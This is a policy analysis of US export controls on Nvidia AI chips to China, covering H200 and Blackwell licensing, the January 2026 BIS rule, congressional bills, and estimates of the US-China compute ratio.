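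The effect would be larger for companies that cannot get H200s. Nvidia has stopped sending them, and Beijing decides how many of the H200s in Hong Kong may enter the mainland. For these companies, the lag in use could exceed the legal lag, at least in the chips available for expansion.

As a condition, Beijing wants each company to keep most of its H200s outside the mainland, but a foreign data center may now need an American license to provide a Chinese company with more than 758 of them. A company with Washington's permission to buy 100,000 H200s could have trouble finding a place to use them. Using them in Hong Kong wouldn't solve this problem, because the American rule counts Hong Kong as part of China.

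However, enforcement may be difficult because the main restriction depends on what a supplier knows about a data center's customers, and an operator can hide who they are. The penalty for missing the 90-day deadline also mainly affects future supplies. That is a serious threat to a cloud company that wants to buy Rubin, but a weaker one to an operator that already has all the chips it needs and a Chinese customer willing to pay for them.

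BIS has more influence over governments. According to Stan, it could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, more license requirements or trade blacklisting. The rule may still change, since BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects disputes over the threshold and how to add up linked sites.

Even under strict enforcement, Chinese companies would have some Blackwell chips: up to 200 B300s at a site, any larger amounts that BIS licenses, and any that are smuggled in. The best chip they use might therefore stay one generation behind the frontier. Strict enforcement would have a larger effect on how many of these chips a company could use together, and so on the size of the models it could train on them.

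## Whether the chips China may buy will keep getting newer

The H200 has been the exportable chip since December 2025, and allowing a newer one would take a new decision by the American government. President Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have both said that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China once the company has something better. But Congress is close to barring such sales for at least 18 months. A newer exportable chip looks unlikely before mid-2028 and quite possible after that.

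### What counts as a ratchet

Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, warn that the Trump administration "risks exporting increasingly advanced chips in essentially unlimited numbers". "Increasingly advanced" describes a ratchet, in which each approval allows newer chips to be exported and later decisions do not reverse this.

A ratchet requires at least two separate decisions, each allowing China to buy a newer chip, with no lasting reversal. A single approval, however large, is only a loosening. A ratchet also differs from a rule that updates automatically. If the regulations allowed any chip one generation behind the frontier, the B300 would have become exportable when Rubin shipped in August 2026, without anyone approving it. Officials would have to act to stop such a rule from allowing newer chips, whereas in a ratchet they have to approve each newer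 chip and can stop at any step.

The chips China may buy have not steadily gotten newer since 2022. The US government has twice blocked sales of the best chip China could buy, first the H800 in October 2023 and then the H20 in April 2025. The second block lasted only three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

Any argument that the limit only moves up therefore has to start in mid-2025. Since then, the best chip China may buy has gone from something much weaker than the H20 to the H20, and then to the H200. That is two steps up, or one if restoring the H20 doesn't count. Even the H200 only returns TPP to the H800's level.

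A newer exportable chip may be no closer to the frontier. If Washington approves the B300 when Feynman ships in 2028, the exportable chip will be a generation newer than the H200 but still two generations behind the frontier, as the H200 is now.

### Four kinds of limit

Whether the gap grows as Nvidia's products advance depends on what the limit refers to. There are four main possibilities:

- A fixed performance ceiling allows any chip below a set figure, such as a TPP of 21,000. The gap widens whenever Nvidia ships a better chip.
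- A fixed number of generations behind allows newer chips each time Nvidia starts a new generation. The gap in generations stays the same, and the performance ratio changes only with the size of Nvidia's improvements.
- Parity allows chips up to the level of the best one China makes in quantity. The limit rises at the speed of Chinese chipmakers.
- A cap on volume restricts how many chips China can buy, whatever their quality.

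The table below shows the first three for December 2026 and late 2028. It assumes that frontier TPP keeps growing about 1.7-fold per year, which would give Feynman a TPP of roughly 400,000, and that Rubin Ultra ships before then with twice Rubin's speed.

| Limit | Highest exportable TPP, December 2026 | Frontier TPP divided by this | Highest exportable TPP, late 2028 | Frontier TPP divided by this |
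|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 21,000 | 21,000 | 6.7 | 21,000 | 19 |
| One generation behind | 60,000 (B300) | 2.3 | 280,000 (Rubin Ultra) | 1.4 |
| Two generations behind | 15,832 (H200) | 8.8 | 60,000 (B300) | 6.7 |
| Parity with Huawei | about 12,000 | 12 | about 15,800 | 25 |

The parity figures start from Phillips-Robins and Tan's comparison of the H200 with Huawei's 910C, which they call China's best chip. The H200 has about 32 percent more processing power, so the 910C's TPP is about 12,000 (15,832 / 1.32). *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) says Huawei doesn't expect to match the H200 until late 2027, and the company would then need time to produce the new chip in quantity.

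Limiting sales to parity with Chinese chips would be much stricter than it sounds, because it would rule out the H200 today. If parity also applied to memory bandwidth, it would rule out the H20, whose bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,200 for Huawei's 910C.

The Trump administration has reportedly considered a limit that moves with the frontier. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite a plan to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". The H200 roughly fitted that description in December 2025. A year later the B200 would fit it too, since it reached customers around the start of 2025. The administration has not approved the B200, so if it ever adopted this standard, it is not applying it as a rule.

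The effect of a volume cap depends on what officials count. A cap on the number of chips tightens over time if the approved model stays the same, because each chip equals a shrinking share of the computing power American companies install. It loosens if officials approve a better chip and keep the same number. A cap tied to the two countries' total computing power would avoid both problems, but someone would have to measure those totals.

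### The January 2026 rule

The rule now in force combines a performance ceiling with a volume cap and leaves the final decision to officials. It is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. Until then, BIS reviewed applications for chips like the H200 under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would normally refuse them. The rule introduced case-by-case review for chips that meet both of these conditions:

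- a TPP below 21,000
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, counting both HBM and graphics-card memory

The H200 reaches about three quarters of each of the rule's limits. The limits are presumably higher to allow for AMD's MI325X, the rule's other example.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States before going to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains that this route lets the US government collect a 25 percent tariff on the chips. Critics have questioned whether the tariff is legal, according to Lawfare. Sales to Chinese companies' data centers in other countries still face a presumption of denial.

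The exporter also has to certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order, or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users
- the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, including by remote access
- an independent American laboratory will test each shipment before export, which it can do by sampling
- China and Macau will receive no more than half as much of the product, measured by TPP, as American customers have received since it went on sale

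An exporter that meets every condition gets a case-by-case review, not a guaranteed license.

Estimates of how many chips the 50 percent cap permits differ widely. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a paper from IAPS, a Washington think tank on AI policy, estimates about 890,000, based on American sales of a little under two million H200s and MI325Xs in 2025. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate as many as two million. BIS had licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026. If IAPS is right and most of these were H200s and MI325Xs, the licenses nearly fill the cap, although the cap applies to chips exported, not licensed.

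The cap is cumulative and applies to each product separately. Once American companies stop buying H200s, China's H200 allowance stops growing. If BIS later accepts a newer product on the same terms, China would get a separate allowance of those more powerful chips. Phillips-Robins and Tan warn that applying the 50 percent ratio to better chips would narrow the gap between the two countries further.

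### Whether a B30A would qualify

The B30A, the half-size B300 that Washington refused in 2025, would not qualify for case-by-case review.

| Chip | TPP | Below 21,000? | Memory bandwidth, GB per second | Below 6,500? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | yes | 4,800 | yes |
| Half of a B200 | 20,000 | yes | 4,000 | yes |
| B30A (estimated) | 30,000 | no | 4,000 | yes |
| B300 | 60,000 | no | 8,000 | no |
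| Rubin | 140,000 | no | 19,200 | no |

The B30A's TPP is 43 percent over the ceiling only because of the B300's extra FP4 speed. Counted in FP8, its TPP would be 2,500 × 8 = 20,000, which is under the ceiling. Half of a B200 would also be under the ceiling, because the B200 lacks the extra FP4 speed. Such a chip would still be faster than the H200 and could calculate in FP4, so the ceilings by themselves do not keep China a generation behind the B200 and B300.

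Other parts of the rule do more to exclude such a chip. According to the rule's summary, the new policy covers only products that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. The amended regulations omit that date, but the volume cap has much the same effect on any chip made only for China, because it limits sales there to half of the chip's American sales, which would be zero. Nvidia could try to get around the cap by also selling half-size Blackwells to American customers. It would then have to show that making them took no factory capacity from better chips for American users, which would be hard while capacity is tight.

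BIS could still approve the B30A despite the presumption of denial, or rewrite the rule. Nvidia would need one of those decisions, or a new reading of the availability condition, to sell any data-center Blackwell chip in China.

### The argument for a ratchet

The argument that such a decision will come has four premises:

1. The move from the H20 to the H200 set a precedent for approving better chips.
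2. Nvidia will stop making old chips, so sales can continue only if Washington approves newer ones.
3. Beijing turns down chips it finds too weak, so Washington has to offer better ones to sell anything.
4. Officials have already said that Nvidia could sell Blackwell later.

There is a precedent for allowing China to buy better chips. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of the H20 by calling it Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Less than five months later Trump approved the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP and ranked third by that measure. The H20 deal had also provided a justification for sales, because Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of what they earned from them. The government's share rose to 25 percent for the H200, so it now has a larger financial interest in sales.

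But the administration refused Blackwell about a month before it approved the H200 in December, so the approval may have been a compromise that set a precedent for selling only older generations. Phillips-Robins also points out that BIS can limit how many chips a license covers, set an expiry date, or revoke the license. Officials can also change course quickly, as they did in 2025 when they stopped H20 sales and allowed them again three months later.

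Revoking a license does not recover chips that Nvidia has already delivered. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before Washington tightened the rules in 2023. Looser rules can therefore improve China's stock of chips in a way that tighter rules do not later reverse.

Production is a weaker part of the argument. US data centers were already taking some H200s out of service by February 2026, according to Tang and Tran. But Nvidia kept making more for China, IAPS reported, so an old chip can stay in production as long as enough customers want it. Reuters' sources also said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November, so no shortage is near.

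If Nvidia stopped making Hopper chips for good, Washington would have to choose between approving something newer and letting legal sales of data-center chips to China end. Nvidia would press for approval. If officials did nothing, Nvidia would no longer make the chip it was allowed to export, and China would fall further behind.

The evidence on Beijing is mixed. It told Chinese companies to avoid the H20, apparently because the chip is weak, with about a fifth of the TPP of Huawei's 910C. But it then restricted the H200 too, which no Chinese chip matches. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, January 2026) noted that David Sacks, then the White House's AI lead, believed China was "rejecting" the H200. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing approved some foreign chips only if the buyer also bought Chinese ones, in a "70:30" ratio.

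Beijing's desire to protect Huawei explains this pattern better than concern about chip quality does. Chinese companies ordered more than three million workstation cards, which shows that they will take weak chips when they can't get enough strong ones. If Beijing mainly wants to reserve customers for Chinese chipmakers, it won't necessarily let in a better American chip.

The premise could become stronger in a year or two. Beijing seems most willing to allow American chips for training, where Chinese substitutes are weakest. If Huawei matches the H200 in late 2027 and can make the new chip in large numbers, Beijing will have little reason to allow H200s even for training. An American administration that wanted to keep selling chips to China would then have to offer Blackwell.

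### What officials have said about selling Blackwell later

Bessent was the first senior official to suggest that Blackwell chips could eventually be sold to China. On November 4, 2025, he told CNBC that in "12 or 24 months" they might be "two, three, four (levels) down their chip stack" and that "at that point, they could be sold off," according to a Reuters report by Heavey, Lawder and Chiacu. The Washington Examiner's *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips* reports that he called Blackwell the "crown jewel" but said other chips had held that position only 12 to 18 months earlier.

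The 12 months he gave ended in November 2026 without an approval. His other test was the number of levels, and the result depends on which Blackwell he meant. The B200 is already two levels down, behind Rubin and the B300. The B300 is one level down and will be two levels down when Rubin Ultra ships.

In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump mentioned selling Blackwell in two or three years, which would be late 2028 or late 2029. Bessent had suggested late 2026 or late 2027, so the suggested date moved back by about two years in one year.

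On Trump's schedule, Blackwell would also be further behind the frontier when approved than the H200 was. The H200 was one generation behind in December 2025, with a TPP ratio of 3.8. If Feynman ships on time, the B300 would be two generations behind in late 2028, with a TPP ratio of about 6.7 on the estimate used above.

Trump's other remarks that month were less encouraging for Nvidia. On November 20 he said he wanted only older-generation chips to go to China and would not mind if none did, according to The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026). Nine days later he ruled out Blackwell when a reporter asked about it. All these statements fit a policy of selling older chips, but they don't commit him to selling any.

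Officials have also used conflicting standards. In July 2025 Bessent said Washington would license the H20 if Chinese companies already had an equivalent chip, which is a parity standard (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). On August 13 he defended the same sale by comparing the H20 with other American chips, saying it was "four, five, six levels down the chip stack" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Both standards supported selling the H20, at least when judged by arithmetic speed. They conflict for Blackwell, which could soon be several levels down Nvidia's range and still be far better than anything Huawei makes.

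The promise to sell Blackwell is therefore better evidence of how officials think than of what they will do. They treat a chip's age as a reason to sell it, which makes it more likely that China will be allowed to buy newer and newer chips over time. But they have not said how old a chip must be before it can be sold, and the next president may decide differently.

### Bills that would fix or review the limit

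While officials talked about selling Blackwell later, the administration tightened other parts of its policy. In November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centers, which would make little sense if it were about to sell them the same chips directly. Congress has gone further and tried to write limits into law.

Congress's first attempt to restrict these sales was the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling to China and other countries under an arms embargo. Fortune reported in November 2025 that concern about Blackwell sales was one of the main motives for the bill. The Senate passed a version that year, but Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove the measure from the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A July release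 from Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) says that the January rule adopted the bill's core principles. The rule's requirement that exports not delay American orders reflects them.

Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, now lead a stronger bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act. The House and Senate versions initially took different approaches.

The House version would have Congress review chip licenses much as it has reviewed arms sales since 1976. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, explains that BIS would send each proposed license to Congress, which would have 30 days to block it by enacting a joint resolution. Existing licenses would end as soon as the bill became law. BIS would then have to deny all new licenses until 14 days after Congress received a national security strategy, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Tom's Hardware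 pointed out that Congress could use these powers to stop H200 sales that the administration had approved.

The House bill mostly uses the thresholds of the 2023 export rule, including a TPP of 4,800, and adds a memory bandwidth threshold of 1,400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, the workstation card that Chinese companies have ordered by the million, is just under the bandwidth threshold, at 1,398.

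The Senate version divides chips by performance into "covered" and "restricted" circuits, according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. FDD Action (2026) said in an April statement that the bill would turn Trump's existing refusal to allow sales of Blackwell-class chips into law. Banks's office says the bill would codify the controls in the January rule, so it leaves room for H200 sales.

In July 2026, Senate leaders planned to add the bill to the defense package along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to an article reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sold abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat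 to global supply chains*).

Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair and the last important holdout, backed the measures for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, relaying a Bloomberg report, says the package would now bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Kommersant had described the ban as covering every Nvidia chip, but Faisal's account is later and more detailed. If it is right, H200 sales could continue under congressional review.

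The package has not yet passed, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should leave chip limits out of the bill because they would harm the American chip industry.

An 18-month ban would be more likely to delay sales of newer chips to China than to prevent them. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the ban's minimum period would end around the end of June 2028, a few months before the earliest date Trump gave for selling Blackwell. He could therefore sign the bill and still keep to his schedule.

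The review power is limited because a joint resolution needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. A president determined to allow Blackwell sales in late 2028 could probably do so unless Congress extended the ban. But each approval would lead to a public fight, which a bipartisan majority has now shown it is willing to have.

Whether China can buy newer chips also depends on how the final law defines a restricted chip. If it used the January rule's ceilings, half of a B200 would count as an H200-class product, and Nvidia would have a reason to apply for a license. A ban defined by generation would cover that chip, but it would also cover slow chips that use the Blackwell design.

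### Reasons for a moving limit and for a widening gap

The disagreement over Blackwell is partly about what export controls should achieve. Tang and Tran found it unclear whether the January rule was meant to cap China's capability, slow its growth, or merely shape the conditions under which it develops. A fixed limit suits the first aim, and a moving one suits the other two better.

American officials have changed their minds before about how far ahead of China to stay. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, policymakers before 2022 generally wanted to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. In 2022 the Biden administration decided that lead was no longer enough. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States would "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The Trump administration has partly returned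 to the older approach.

Supporters of a moving limit argue that a fixed one becomes pointless. "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology," Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a press release when the January rule came out. He expected H200 sales to strengthen American technology companies. Bessent similarly argued that if China already has an equivalent chip, a ban only costs Nvidia sales and pushes customers toward its competitors.

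This argument is persuasive when China can make an equivalent chip in large numbers. It has no equivalent to the H200 yet, and even when Huawei matches the H200's performance, the January ceiling of 21,000 will still be about a third higher. Quantity is a larger problem for the argument. Phillips-Robins cites public estimates that American companies would produce at least fifty times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones in 2026. While Chinese production is that small, American chips mostly add to China's supply.

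Those who prefer a widening gap argue that an early advantage in computing power can grow, because more chips allow better AI products, which bring in revenue that companies can spend on research and more chips. Warren adds that selling advanced technology to China is "bad in the short run and worse in the long run", because China copies it and then drives American companies out of business, according to a May release from Senator Jim Banks's office. FDD Action quotes Lin Junyang, an AI lead at Alibaba, as saying that the American advantage in computing power may be "one to two orders of magnitude".

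The widening gap also has a drawback, because Chinese companies that cannot buy useful American chips have a strong reason to help Huawei improve. But Beijing was already pursuing self-sufficiency, and Tang and Tran found no sign that H200 sales were changing that policy. If China will build its own chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips, Washington loses less by refusing to sell them.

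Phillips-Robins and Tan propose a compromise that would let Nvidia sell China a limited number of chips that match the best ones China makes in commercially relevant quantities. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei for customers, while Chinese developers would not automatically benefit from faster American progress. Counting only chips made in those quantities would stop Huawei from raising the performance limit with a few prototypes.

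They suggest setting the cap to preserve an American advantage in total computing power of perhaps 8 or 9 to 1, slightly below their estimate of the current ratio. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, wants a stricter cap that would stop sales whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1.

The quality part of the proposal is easier to apply than the quantity part because officials can test a Huawei chip but have to estimate how many Huawei makes. The administration thought Huawei could produce 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Smuggling and the lifespan of older chips add more uncertainty. Moolenaar suggests a yearly estimate, so a single error could lead officials to wrongly approve or block a whole year of orders.

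Beijing might also refuse chips that are no better than Huawei's, even if Chinese companies wanted them, as it has done with many H200s.

The biggest obstacle to parity is that Washington would have to withdraw the H200, which is about a third more powerful than the 910C, until Huawei caught up, probably in 2028. Officials would lose tariff revenue and anger Nvidia in exchange for a limit that would later rise on its own. They would give up less under Congress's 18-month ban, which leaves the H200's status unchanged.

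## How chip sales would have changed the compute ratio for 2026

The caps that Phillips-Robins, Tan and Moolenaar propose would keep America's total computing power at roughly 8 to 10 times China's. IFP estimates that unlimited sales of B30As or H200s would have cut the US-to-China ratio for new chips made in 2026 to below 7, and in the extreme case to about 1. But Washington refused to allow B30A sales and Beijing kept out most of the H200s, so the United States probably still got 12 to 25 times as much new computing power as China.

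### New chips and installed stock

A compute ratio can compare the chips that each country adds in one year, or all the chips it has installed. The results can be far apart. Suppose the United States starts a year with 70 units of computing power and China with 10:

| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed at the start of the year | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| New chips, without exports | 150 | 5 | 30 |
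| Installed at the end, without exports | 220 | 15 | 15 |
| New chips, with exports | 150 | 50 | 3 |
| Installed at the end, with exports | 220 | 60 | 3.7 |

Without exports, the United States adds 30 times as much compute as China, but its total compute is only 15 times as large because China still has its older chips. With exports, both ratios fall below 4 within a year.

The installed ratio can change this quickly because production is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the year-end stock was new.

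The real installed ratio is close to the starting point in the example. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is wider by owner. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total and five American companies owned over 70 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The count by owner leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's computing power.

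### IFP's nine scenarios for the B30A

IFP's report on Blackwell sales counts only new chips, measured in B300-equivalents, each with the total processing performance (TPP) of one B300. It forecasts that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000.

To estimate the American figure, IFP started with all the Nvidia chips installed by the end of 2025, which it put at 3.34 million B300-equivalents. It assumed that this total would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, adding 4.34 million. Nvidia uses about 63 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, on which almost all American AI chips depend, so IFP divided 4.34 million by 0.63 to get 6.89 million for American chips as a whole. For China, IFP averaged two forecasts of Huawei's output, 62,000 and 160,000, and added 50 percent for other Chinese chipmakers.

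IFP assumed that 75 percent of the American chips not sold to China go to the United States and 25 percent go to U.S. partners. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would get 0.75 × 6.89 million = 5.17 million, which is 31 times China's 167,000.

The other eight scenarios combine four levels of Chinese purchases with two assumptions about supply. If supply is elastic, manufacturers make extra chips for China and American customers get as many as before. If it is inelastic, total production is fixed, so every chip sold to China is one fewer for everyone else.

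| Scenario | China's share of planned production | B300-equivalents from American companies | US advantage, elastic supply | US advantage, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling only | 4% of all American chips | 0.28 million | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Conservative exports | 26% of Nvidia's chips | 1.13 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Baseline exports | 45% of Nvidia's chips | 1.95 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |
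| Aggressive exports | 45% of all American chips | 3.10 million | 1.6 | 0.9 |

In the last case, China gets 1.1 times as much compute as the United States. The 26 percent figure is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45 percent figure is based on 2024, when Chinese companies stockpiled chipmaking machines and several foreign suppliers earned well over 40 percent of their revenue in China.

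The baseline scenario with inelastic supply works as follows:

- China buys 0.45 × 4.34 = 1.95 million B300-equivalents from Nvidia.
- With its own 0.167 million, it has 2.12 million.
- That leaves 6.89 − 1.95 = 4.94 million for everyone else.
- The United States gets 0.75 × 4.94 = 3.70 million.
- The ratio is 3.70 / 2.12 = 1.7.

With elastic supply, the United States keeps its 5.17 million and the ratio is 5.17 / 2.12 = 2.4.

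The same method reproduces all nine ratios, but one of IFP's printed inputs must be a mistake. For aggressive exports with elastic supply, IFP says China would buy 31 percent of planned production, which would give a ratio of 2.2 instead of 1.6. The correct figure is 45 percent of planned production, which is 31 percent of the larger total manufacturers would then make (45 / 145).

The number of chips China buys affects the compute ratio much more than the elasticity of chip supply does. In the baseline scenario, China's new computing power grows almost 13-fold, while inelastic supply reduces that of the United States by 28 percent. The starting point also matters. If China would have smuggled chips anyway, conservative exports lower the ratio from about 11 or 12 instead of 31.

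### The H200 scenarios

In December 2025 IFP repeated the exercise for the H200, with three main changes:

- Chinese companies spend the same amount but get only about 70 percent as much computing power for it, because the H200 has worse price-performance for training.
- They also smuggle in some Blackwell chips, which they would have had no reason to do if they could buy the B30A.
- Each ratio comes in two versions, one with American companies using Blackwell chips in FP8 and one with them using full FP4 speed.

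| | US advantage in FP8 | US advantage in FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 | 49 |
| Unlimited H200 sales, weakest Chinese demand | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited H200 sales, strongest Chinese demand | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The first row differs from the earlier ratio of 31 because that ratio was based on TPP. In FP8 the B300 reaches only two thirds of its TPP, so China's production is worth about 250,000 B300s instead of 167,000. Dividing the American total of 5.17 million by 250,000 gives a ratio of about 21. The B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. IFP assumed that about 70 percent of new American computing power could benefit from this speedup and that Chinese-made chips could not. The American total then grows 2.4-fold (0.7 × 3 + 0.3), which raises the ratio to about 49.

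The report's summary gives a single range for unlimited H200 sales, 6.7 to 1.2, while the main text gives the two ranges in the table. The summary combines the highest ratio with FP4 and the lowest ratio without it. The difference between 1.2 and 1.3 is probably rounding, since IFP's assumptions give about 1.25. The main text also links the range of 4.0 to 1.3 to companies that use FP4 at scale, but it must apply to companies that do not, because FP4 can only increase the American advantage.

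Legal sales cause only part of the fall in the FP8 ratio from 21 to 4.0. Smuggling at the assumed rate of 4 percent would lower the ratio to about 10 even without any H200 exports.

In an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire considered the sale of three million H200s to China in 2026. He estimated that they would take up about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produces, and give China more computing power in one year than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance each got a quarter of the chips, each could build a data center almost three times as powerful as Colossus was in December 2025.

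McGuire did not calculate a ratio between the two countries' compute, but one can be calculated from IFP's production figures. Measured by TPP, three million H200s equal 792,000 B300s, almost five times China's own production. With elastic supply and no smuggling, selling them to China would reduce the American advantage from 31 times to 5.4 times. Measured in FP8, the advantage would fall from 21 times to 3.6 times.

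The January 2026 rule allowed far fewer chips than that. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, put the limit at the equivalent of 890,000 H200s and China's own production at 390,000. Exports up to the limit would therefore more than triple China's supply. IAPS similarly estimated an increase of over 250 percent. With IFP's production figures, the United States would still have a 13-fold advantage by TPP, or about 9-fold in FP8, if China received 890,000 H200s.

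### Competition for memory and factory capacity

The B30A scenarios assume that, when supply is inelastic, the United States and its partners lose exactly as much computing power as China gains. The loss may be larger for the H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that each H200 made for China displaces B200 production equal to 1.7 times the H200's performance.

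The estimate depends on memory. An H200 needs six stacks of HBM, and a B200 needs eight stacks of the same kind. If Nvidia cannot get more of them, each new H200 uses up the memory for 6/8 = 0.75 of a B200. In FP8, the comparison is:

- lost B200 production: 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion operations per second
- China's gain: 1,979 trillion operations per second
- loss divided by gain: 3,375 / 1,979 = 1.7

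On this reasoning, 100,000 H200s for China would displace 75,000 B200s. IFP estimates that the loss would be larger if the memory would otherwise have gone into Amazon's Trainium3 (almost twice China's gain) or Microsoft's Maia 200 (close to 2.6 times).

These are maximum figures because they assume that memory is the scarcest part and that its production cannot expand. An H200 has one processor die and a B200 has two of about the same size. If dies were the only shortage, each H200 would displace half a B200, and the loss would be only 1.1 times China's gain.

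In 2026 every important part was scarce. TSMC's chief executive had said in November 2025 that demand for its 3-nanometer production, which Rubin uses, was three times its capacity. The three big HBM manufacturers had sold out for the year, and Micron, one of the three, expected to meet only half to two thirds of its customers' demand for memory. TSMC makes the H200 on an older process, but 85 to 90 percent of the tools are the same for both processes, so it can convert production lines between the two.

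Nvidia's decisions are the best evidence of a direct trade-off. In early March it reportedly stopped making H200s while it waited for Beijing's approval, and used the capacity for Vera Rubin. Later that month, Huang said H200 production for China would restart.

Selling chips that Nvidia had already made takes no memory or factory time from other products, unlike making new ones. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and made about 250,000 more by early March, according to IFP. Few customers seemed to want the old stock, as sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

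There are some signs of American interest, though. The typical price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, and some American companies might have bought the chips at the $27,000 price reportedly offered to Chinese buyers.

Supply was therefore fairly elastic for the first 700,000 H200s and probably inelastic after that. The 250,000 new ones displaced at most 188,000 B200s, about 2 percent of the American production that IFP had forecast for the year. McGuire's three million would have required about two million new H200s, which could have displaced up to 1.5 million B200s, or about 15 percent of forecast production.

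### How the assumptions held up

Chinese demand was about as strong as IFP expected. IFP's H200 scenarios imply sales of about two million chips in the weakest-demand case and 3.4 million in the baseline case. By January 2026, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million, and the license applications that Mast published in November covered 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips.

Companies may apply for more chips than they end up buying. At $27,000 each, 3.4 million H200s would cost $92 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expected to earn only about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. But Chinese companies also ordered a reported $70 billion of Nvidia's workstation cards, so very large purchases of H200s were plausible. IFP's mistake was expecting Beijing to let Chinese companies buy H200s freely.

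IFP's forecast of Chinese production now looks too low. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips this year, with the combined performance of 880,000 H100s. That equals 232,000 B300s by TPP, about twice IFP's average for Huawei.

The main reason is that Huawei found a way around the HBM shortage. Half of the 1.5 million chips are Ascend 950PRs, which use a cheaper and slower kind of memory. Their bandwidth is 1,600 gigabytes per second, a third of the H200's, so they are less useful for generating answers than their TPP suggests. The lower of the two forecasts that IFP averaged had Huawei's output falling by more than half in 2026, but Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise by 60 percent.

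IFP underestimated American production as well. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output for 2026 at 23 million H100-equivalents, which equals 9.1 million B300s in FP8 performance. That is more than twice the 4.34 million IFP expected. The two errors largely cancel out in the ratio.

FP4 probably adds less to the American advantage than IFP assumed. Huawei's Ascend 950 can also calculate in FP4, at twice its FP8 speed. Rubin is only twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8, while the B300 is three times as fast. In 2026 American companies still used FP4 mostly for running models rather than training them.

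### The ratio for 2026 as it turned out

Epoch AI's production estimates, used here to recalculate the ratio for new chips, are in H100-equivalents based on FP8 speed, so one H200 counts as one. If Nvidia's 23 million in 2026 are 63 percent of American AI computing power and the United States keeps 75 percent of the total, as IFP assumed, the United States gets 23 / 0.63 × 0.75 = 27.4 million. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of Chinese production, which puts China's total at 1.1 million.

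| What China gets in 2026 | Million H100-equivalents | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips only | 1.10 | 25 |
| Chinese-made chips and 89,000 H200s | 1.19 | 23 |
| Chinese-made chips and 600,000 H200s | 1.70 | 16 |
| Chinese-made chips, 600,000 H200s and 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents | 2.36 | 12 |

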